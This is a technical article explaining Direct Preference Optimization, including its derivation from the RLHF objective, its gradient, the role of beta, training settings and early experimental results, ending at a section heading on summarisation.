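# Direct Preference Optimization: the standard objective and how well it has worked

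## Training on human comparisons before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model to human preferences. Training consists of minimizing a single classification loss on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure at the time. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. DPO starts from the same objective and the same kind of data, so nearly every term in its loss comes from RLHF, and most disputes about how well DPO works are about which parts of RLHF one can safely drop.

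RLHF and DPO are both part of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes both methods) and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program, such as an answer checker, computes the reward.

### Responses, probabilities and pairs

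A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

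Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model as a probability distribution over responses. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long responses usually have far lower log-probabilities than short ones. For example, a response of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −139.

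Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increases this sum on example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. It used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers written by hired labellers. SFT's weakness is that it never shows the model that one answer is worse than another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the likelihood loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. The InstructGPT SFT models also began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, yet further passes still improved human ratings.

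A preference pair supplies the missing information. It consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). People find it easier to compare responses than to score them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their comparisons were noisy, though, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

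### A reward from comparisons

To turn such noisy verdicts into a number that a training algorithm can raise, RLHF needs an assumption about where the verdicts come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the gap between the two scores:

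$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(g),\qquad\text{where the gap } g=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. The model also assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality and disagree only by chance. This assumption is convenient but surely false in places.

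The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by removing the layer that predicts tokens and having the network output one number instead. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which is the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the labels people actually gave. If the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the pair costs 0.31. Equal scores cost 0.69, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. The loss therefore falls as the network learns to put the two responses in the right order by a wide gap.

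The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so the labels leave little room for improvement. Some of the errors are systematic, however. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Training a policy to maximise such a score can therefore encourage longer outputs.

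### The objective and its penalty

Training a policy only to maximise the reward model's score fails, because the reward model has learned from a narrow range of responses and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies, each optimised more strongly for the reward than the last. Human ratings rose at first and then fell, and under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

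The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If only two responses existed, and the reference model gave each 50% while the policy gave them 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

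RLHF then seeks the policy with the best balance of reward and drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. A response with reward 2 and log-ratio 5 scores 1.5 when beta is 0.1, and −0.5 when beta is 0.5. The objective has an exact solution in theory, which DPO uses. RLHF approaches that solution by sampling responses and adjusting the model.

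For Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and held it near outputs that the reward model could judge. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, and the penalty alone kept the text coherent and on topic. Beta was hard to set because runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore wrote a controller that adjusted beta during training to reach a target divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent reinforcement learning work on language models omits the penalty.

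### One step of PPO

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because the policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens, and the sampling step is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning instead estimates from samples how to change the policy's parameters to improve the objective. The usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

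1. **Sample.** The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 for summarisation.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response one number. The training program subtracts beta times the log-ratio, spreading this penalty over the tokens.
3. **Estimate the advantage.** One score for a whole response gives no clue as to which tokens earned it. A further network, the value network, therefore predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, in its simplest form, the reward that followed minus that prediction. If the prediction was 0.8 and the reward came to 1.5, the advantage is 0.7, and the update should make that token more likely in that place.
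4. **Update, with a clip.** The program adjusts the policy to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits. It also corrects the value network's predictions.

The clip sets those limits. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and $A_t$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

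$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggested, a good token brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as likely, and a bad token brings none once it has become 0.8 times as likely. This lets the program make several passes over one batch (four, for Ziegler and colleagues) before it samples a new one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Those networks were tiny, so the scores explain why the clip exists but don't measure how much a language model needs it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a bound on how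 far a single update may move the policy.

The clip and the KL penalty both compare the policy with an earlier model. The clip uses the policy that generated the current batch, perhaps a minute earlier, while the penalty uses the reference model, which stays fixed for the entire run. DPO keeps the reference model but has nothing like the clip.

PPO-style RLHF thus involves four networks, which Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out roughly like this:

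| Network | What it computes | Updated during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responses and their log-probabilities | Yes |
| Value network | Predicted reward still to come, at each token | Yes |
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | No |
| Reference model | Log-probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, value network and reward model the same size. With a policy of 6.7 billion parameters, these three models and the reference model have about 27 billion parameters in total, and training requires additional memory. Reinforcement learning for that policy took about 320 GPU-days. Ouyang and colleagues paired policies of up to 175 billion parameters with reward models of 6 billion. They did this to save compute and because training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made such a model a poor starting point for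 the value network.

Interactions between the networks also caused instability. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because, when it shared them with the policy, its updates could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. There are also many settings to tune, including beta, the clip range and the number of passes per batch, and testing each choice takes a slow and expensive run. Rafailov and colleagues called the procedure complex and often unstable. They were proposing an alternative and may have overstated this a little, but Lambert, whose book on RLHF treats it as crucial to strong models, also describes it as far more costly than instruction tuning. Some of these problems are specific to PPO and don't apply to all reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute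 the extra compute and memory to the value network, which later algorithms omit. Comparisons in 2024 examined how far better settings fix the remaining problems.

### Where the responses come from, and who judges them

PPO learns from responses that the policy has just generated, which are called on-policy data. Offline data are responses collected beforehand, often from other models, and they stay the same as the policy changes. RLHF commonly uses both. People label a stock of responses in advance, the reward model learns from that stock, and the reward model then scores new responses during PPO. DPO in its original form uses only offline data. Its pairs are fixed before training starts, and the policy generates no new responses during training.

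Ziegler and colleagues ran an early test of whether stale comparisons harm training. In one condition, the reward model learned only from responses by the original language model. In the other, labellers kept judging new responses as the policy improved, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a given style, they preferred the two policies about equally. Both policies trained on their own samples, so the experiment tests only the effect of the labels' age, not what happens when the policy does not sample at all. The results suggest that the harm from stale comparisons depends on the task and on how far training moves the policy from the model that wrote the labelled responses.

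The most common measure in this field is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge may be a person or, in much work since 2023, another language model, which costs far less and has biases of its own. RLHF became well known through such results. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time.

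The gap between those two figures shows how much a win rate depends on the opponent. It also depends on length. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the best model-written summaries to human-written ones, but the models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length cut the preference by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Judges can also reward the wrong thing. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copying is a quick sign of accuracy, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text.

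## The DPO objective, derived and computed

Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the reference model. They solved it for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry loss that normally trains a reward model, which gave them a loss that trains the language model directly. The algebra uses nothing harder than logarithms, but it relies on several conditions, and DPO and RLHF can produce different policies wherever one of them fails.

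### The best policy for a given reward

Take any reward function $r$ and a single prompt $x$. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

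$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, though, because its values over all possible responses add up to something other than 1. Their sum is the partition function:

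$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big]-\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The partition function depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy, so the choice of policy affects only the KL term. That term is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier uses of this formula in reinforcement learning, going back to 2007.

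In words, the optimum takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over beta, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Suppose that only three responses exist:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum with beta 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Optimum with beta 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
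| Optimum with beta 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

With beta at 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-reward responses only mildly, and B is still more likely than C because the reference model gave B three times the probability. With beta at 0.1, nearly all the probability goes to C. A response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero in every row, however high its reward.

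The formula can't be used directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens alone.

### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

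The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. In the three-response example with beta at 1, $\log Z$ is 0.77 and the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding 0.77 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The offset contains the sum that nobody can compute, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes $\beta\log Z(x)$ entirely:

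$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(y_1)-h^*(y_2)\big]\Big),\qquad\text{where } h^*(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This equation links people's preferences to an optimal policy that nobody has yet. DPO treats that policy as the unknown. It puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

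$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

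This is the reward-model loss of RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's output. Lambert says people often misunderstand this point. DPO does fit a reward model, and the network being trained is the optimal policy for that reward model.

The implicit reward can also be used on its own as a score. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries, then computed the margin of every training pair. They treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie (about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data). Retraining without those pairs produced better summaries, so the margins seem to carry some information about how clear each preference was.

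### What the cancelled term leaves open

Preference data can't determine the offset because it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They then prove that every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its partition function equals 1 because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. DPO's form of the reward can therefore express any pattern of preferences that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can.

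The same offset causes trouble in PPO. Suppose every sensible answer gets a reward near 5 on one prompt and near −3 on another. A reward of 4 is then poor on the first prompt but would be excellent on the second, and an update that ignores this difference is very noisy. PPO therefore subtracts a value network's estimate of the typical reward for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this typical reward is essentially $\beta\log Z(x)$, and that DPO doesn't need to estimate it because it only compares answers to the same prompt. They offer this as a theoretical explanation of PPO's instability, without an experiment that isolates the effect.

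### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum under certain conditions, but not that they follow the same trajectory in training or that either one reaches that optimum.

The proof requires a positive beta and a reference model that gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models meet the second requirement in theory, because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. In practice, a response with a log-probability of −300 is effectively impossible. The policy would need an enormous log-ratio to generate it, and no realistic reward is large enough to produce one.

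DPO also inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption from reward modelling, but does not require it. Chen and colleagues point out that the expression for the margin follows from the KL-penalised objective alone. They inserted this expression into two older statistical models that allow for ties, and both worked as training losses. Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model to derive a version for rankings of several responses, but Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

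The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, with each response's probability adjustable independently. A real policy is a network whose parameters affect all responses at once, so lowering the probability of one sentence also changes the probabilities of its paraphrases. Gradient descent on such a network may stop well short of the optimum. PPO has the same limitation, but the two methods won't necessarily miss the optimum in the same way.

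The least realistic condition is having unlimited comparisons that cover all responses, which would determine every difference in reward between responses and hence the whole policy. A real dataset has a few responses per prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for those responses. RLHF learns from equally few labels, but its reward model then scores whatever the policy generates during PPO. That score may be wrong, but it responds when the policy starts to generate something odd. The DPO loss changes only if the odd behavior also changes the probabilities of the responses in the dataset.

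Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model and then having people label them, which keeps the data close to what the policy writes at the start of training. But practitioners often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. If the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference model. This makes the responses in the data reasonably probable under the reference model, even though they weren't sampled from it.

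Finally, most datasets record only one verdict per pair, which is too few to show how strong a preference is. If 73% of people prefer the chosen response, the average loss over their verdicts is lowest at a margin of 1, because $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. With a single verdict, the preference looks unanimous, and the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows, for any positive beta. Only the other pairs, a low learning rate and a short run keep the policy from moving ever further from the reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source implementation, lists more than a dozen alternative losses. One of them, IPO, comes from researchers who argue that the standard loss can overfit.

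### One pair, worked through

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. The rejected response is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the chosen one. Training normally starts with the policy as a copy of the reference model, so for every pair in the dataset both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The table shows this starting point and three states the policy might reach later.

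| Policy log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Log-ratios | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50, −48 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −49.5, −48.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| −47, −52 | 3, −4 | 0.3, −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| −56, −63 | −6, −15 | −0.6, −1.5 | 0.9 | 0.341 |

After training, the policy's log-probabilities are −47 for the chosen response and −52 for the rejected one. As intended, the chosen response has become about 20 times more likely than before and the rejected one about 55 times less likely. The margin is 0.7, and the loss has fallen to 0.403.

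The values −56 and −63 give an even lower loss of 0.341, although the chosen response is now about 400 times less likely than it was at the start. The loss still falls because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, and the rejected response has become about 3.3 million times less likely. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely. When the chosen response becomes less likely while the margin grows, the effect is called likelihood displacement.

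A positive margin also doesn't mean that the policy has come to favour the chosen response. At −49.5 and −48.5 the margin is 0.1, so the pair counts as correctly ordered, yet the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. The reason is easier to see when the terms are grouped by model instead of by response:

$$m=\beta\Big[\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

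The first difference compares the two responses under the policy, and the second compares them under the reference model. For the policy values −47 and −52, the first difference is 5 and the second is −2, so the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7, as before. The original code computes the loss in this form and names the two differences `pi_logratios` and `ref_logratios`. These names can mislead because each difference compares two responses under one model, whereas a log-ratio as used here compares two models on one response.

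With this grouping, the chosen response becomes the more probable one only when the margin exceeds beta times the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response. That threshold is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the example. It can be far higher when the responses differ in length, since a long response has a lower log-probability almost regardless of its quality. If the reference model gives a long chosen response −150 and a short rejected one −80, the margin must exceed 7, which already corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9% for the chosen response. (Length-normalised versions of DPO divide by the number of tokens.) Most margins can therefore be positive during training while the policy still assigns more probability to most of the rejected responses than to the chosen ones.

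### What each update does

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For the margin of a single pair, the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the derivative of the margin itself. Multiplying the two pieces together gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

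This is the form in the main text of the paper. The derivation in its appendix has the chosen and rejected responses swapped by mistake inside the sigmoid. Lambert works through the same steps and gets the main-text form.

The final bracket sets the direction of the update. Its first term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for the chosen response, and its second is the same gradient for the rejected response with the sign reversed. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so each term applies to every token in its response, with the same weight throughout. If the two responses begin with identical words, the terms cancel exactly for those words. After the responses diverge, the update pushes down every token of the rejected response, including good ones. PPO uses a value network to estimate which tokens deserve credit, but DPO has no equivalent.

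The sigmoid is the weight, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the margin between the pair's implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training. If the pair is in the wrong order with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 0.7 it is 0.33, and at a margin of 5 it is below 0.01, so pairs that the model already separates clearly have little effect on training. Beta, at the front, scales the whole update.

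The reference model appears in this expression only inside the weight. Liu and colleagues describe DPO's KL constraint as implicit in its use of the reference model, but that constraint has little effect in the gradient, where no term measures the KL divergence or pulls the policy back towards the reference model. For most pairs, the reference model only determines when the pair's gradient contribution fades. A pair with a negative or small margin continues to change the policy, however far the policy has already moved on everything else.

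The weight also depends on how the model currently orders the two responses, not on how confident the labeller was. As Lambert notes, standard DPO treats a pair the same way whether the chosen response is far better or barely better. If a pair is mislabelled and the model has learned the right order from other pairs, the mislabelled pair has a negative margin, so its weight is among the highest in the batch.

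### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tested an unlikelihood baseline that omits the weight. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the rejected response's term. It also has no reference model, because the reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight.

Rafailov and colleagues found the baseline's output generally meaningless on summarisation and dialogue, so they left it out of those comparisons and kept it only for a simpler task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. The paper includes two of the baseline's summaries of Reddit posts, each with a few words related to the post followed by the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

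They blame unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and the mathematics supports this. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it has no lower limit. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to the network's score for it is $1-p$. This slope is close to zero when the token is almost certain, so raising the score further has little effect. When the token is almost impossible, the slope is close to 1, so the downward push doesn't weaken as the token becomes rarer. The part of the objective that lowers likelihood can therefore keep changing the network after the changes have stopped being useful, and the damage spreads to all other text through the shared parameters.

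The two printed samples and the general remark show that the bracketed term alone is not a safe training signal, and that DPO's stability comes largely from the weight in front of it. They don't establish that the method must fail at every setting, since a small coefficient or early stopping might have prevented the failure. The weight is only a partial remedy. It shrinks as the margin grows and sets no lower limit on the probability of either response, which is why the policy can reach values like −56 and −63.

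### What beta does

In the RLHF objective, beta sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the log-ratios. Hugging Face's documentation says that beta controls "the strength of the preference signal" and that a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. These descriptions are consistent, though they sound like opposites. A larger multiplier gives the policy more margin for the same change in probabilities, so the loss becomes low after a smaller change and the policy stays closer to where it began.

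Chen and colleagues state the relation exactly. If a fraction $\gamma$ of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the worked example, the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are $e^{-2}$, or 0.135 to 1. If 60% of people prefer the chosen response, the preference odds are 1.5. With beta at 0.1, the formula multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which makes the chosen response 7.8 times as probable as the rejected one. With beta at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.5 squared, or 2.25, so even the ideal policy leaves the rejected response 3.3 times as probable as the chosen one. The objective balances people's preferences against the reference model,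 and at this setting a 60% preference isn't strong enough to overturn the reference model's ordering.

For a pair on which people split evenly, the factor is 1 and the ideal policy keeps the reference odds whatever beta is. Chen and colleagues tested a consequence of this in machine translation. They trained some models on pairs with a clear difference in quality and others on the same pairs plus an equal number of near-ties. The models trained with near-ties stayed closer to the reference model, as the formula suggests, but translated worse at almost every level of KL divergence. The theory applies only loosely here, because each near-tie still had a nominal winner. The loss on any one of those pairs therefore fell as its margin grew, and only disagreement between similar pairs could have held the margins near zero.

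Beta also scales the gradient, but common optimisers such as RMSprop and AdamW largely cancel a constant factor because they divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The remaining effect is that a larger beta makes the weight fall sooner. Once the log-ratios of the two responses have moved 7 apart, the weight is 0.33 with beta at 0.1 and 0.03 with beta at 0.5.

The KL distance in DPO depends on the rewards as well as on beta, even at the exact optimum. In an actual run, it also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Lambert's claim that beta sets the distance explicitly in DPO, in contrast to reinforcement learning, is therefore a little too strong.

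### What a training run computes and stores

For each pair, the program joins the prompt to the chosen response and, separately, to the rejected one, and runs both the policy and the reference model on the two texts. For each model and text, it adds up the log-probabilities of only the response tokens. It computes the margin and the loss from these four sums, then updates only the policy. Both models only assign probabilities to existing text, which they can do for all tokens of a response at once, whereas generating a response takes one step per token.

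DPO uses only two networks, compared with four in PPO. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues, that would mean about 13 billion parameters in memory instead of 27 billion. The reference model and the responses never change, so the program can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store two numbers per pair, and unload the reference model before training starts. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory. The saving is probably smaller when training updates all of the policy's parameters, because the policy then also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, which the reference model doesn't need. Hugging Face's trainer has an option for this precomputation, which is off by default.

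The trainer also logs several quantities besides the loss:

- the average implicit reward of the chosen responses and of the rejected ones
- the average margin between them
- the share of pairs with a positive margin, under the name "accuracy"
- the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy

The loss, margin and accuracy don't show whether a run reaches −47 and −52 or −56 and −63. The difference shows up in the average log-probability of the chosen responses and in their average implicit reward, which is negative when they are less likely than under the reference model.

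The settings that Rafailov and colleagues used have lasted remarkably well:

| Setting | Rafailov and colleagues | Hugging Face defaults in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Warm-up | 150 steps, rising linearly from zero | None |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 per device |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | AdamW |

These are starting points, and the right beta varies with the model and the data. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used 0.7 in one translation experiment. The learning rate is a fiftieth of the general default in Hugging Face's training software, and Lambert recalls that practitioners took some time after the paper appeared to discover that DPO works best with rates this low. The documentation suggests a rate about ten times higher for adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that train while the original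 network stays frozen.

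## First results and early adoption, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on continuing film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue, using models with no more than 6 billion parameters. DPO performed best on all three tasks, but only the film-review task had a directly measurable reward, and the dialogue task had no working PPO model for comparison. Developers of open models still adopted DPO within months. Most wanted to improve on supervised fine-tuning at low cost, so they didn't need to know whether DPO was better than PPO.

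### Film reviews with a known reward

Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a film review from the IMDb website, and the policy had to continue it in a positive tone. The starting model was GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary reviews, it wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a separate sentiment classifier scored them. This gave six pairs per prompt, or about 150,000 pairs. The classifier's score also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure each policy's reward exactly.

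Comparing methods on reward alone would be unfair, because a policy can gain reward by drifting further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore made 22 training runs across all methods, including four values of beta for DPO (0.05 to 5) and four target divergences for PPO (3 to 12). Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the higher reward at every divergence. It even did better than two implementations of PPO that received the classifier's score itself in place of a learned reward model, one off-the-shelf and one that the researchers had tuned further.

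The comparison with PPO using the true reward is the most informative, because an inaccurate reward model can't explain PPO's shortfall. PPO also had more information than DPO, which learned only which of two continuations was more positive, not by how much. Since both methods have the same objective, these PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum. Better settings might have reduced the shortfall, as the paper lists only four KL targets for PPO.

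The task also suited DPO unusually well because the reference model had generated both responses in every pair, as recommended in the derivation, and the labels contained no human disagreement.

### Summaries, judged by GPT-4 and by people

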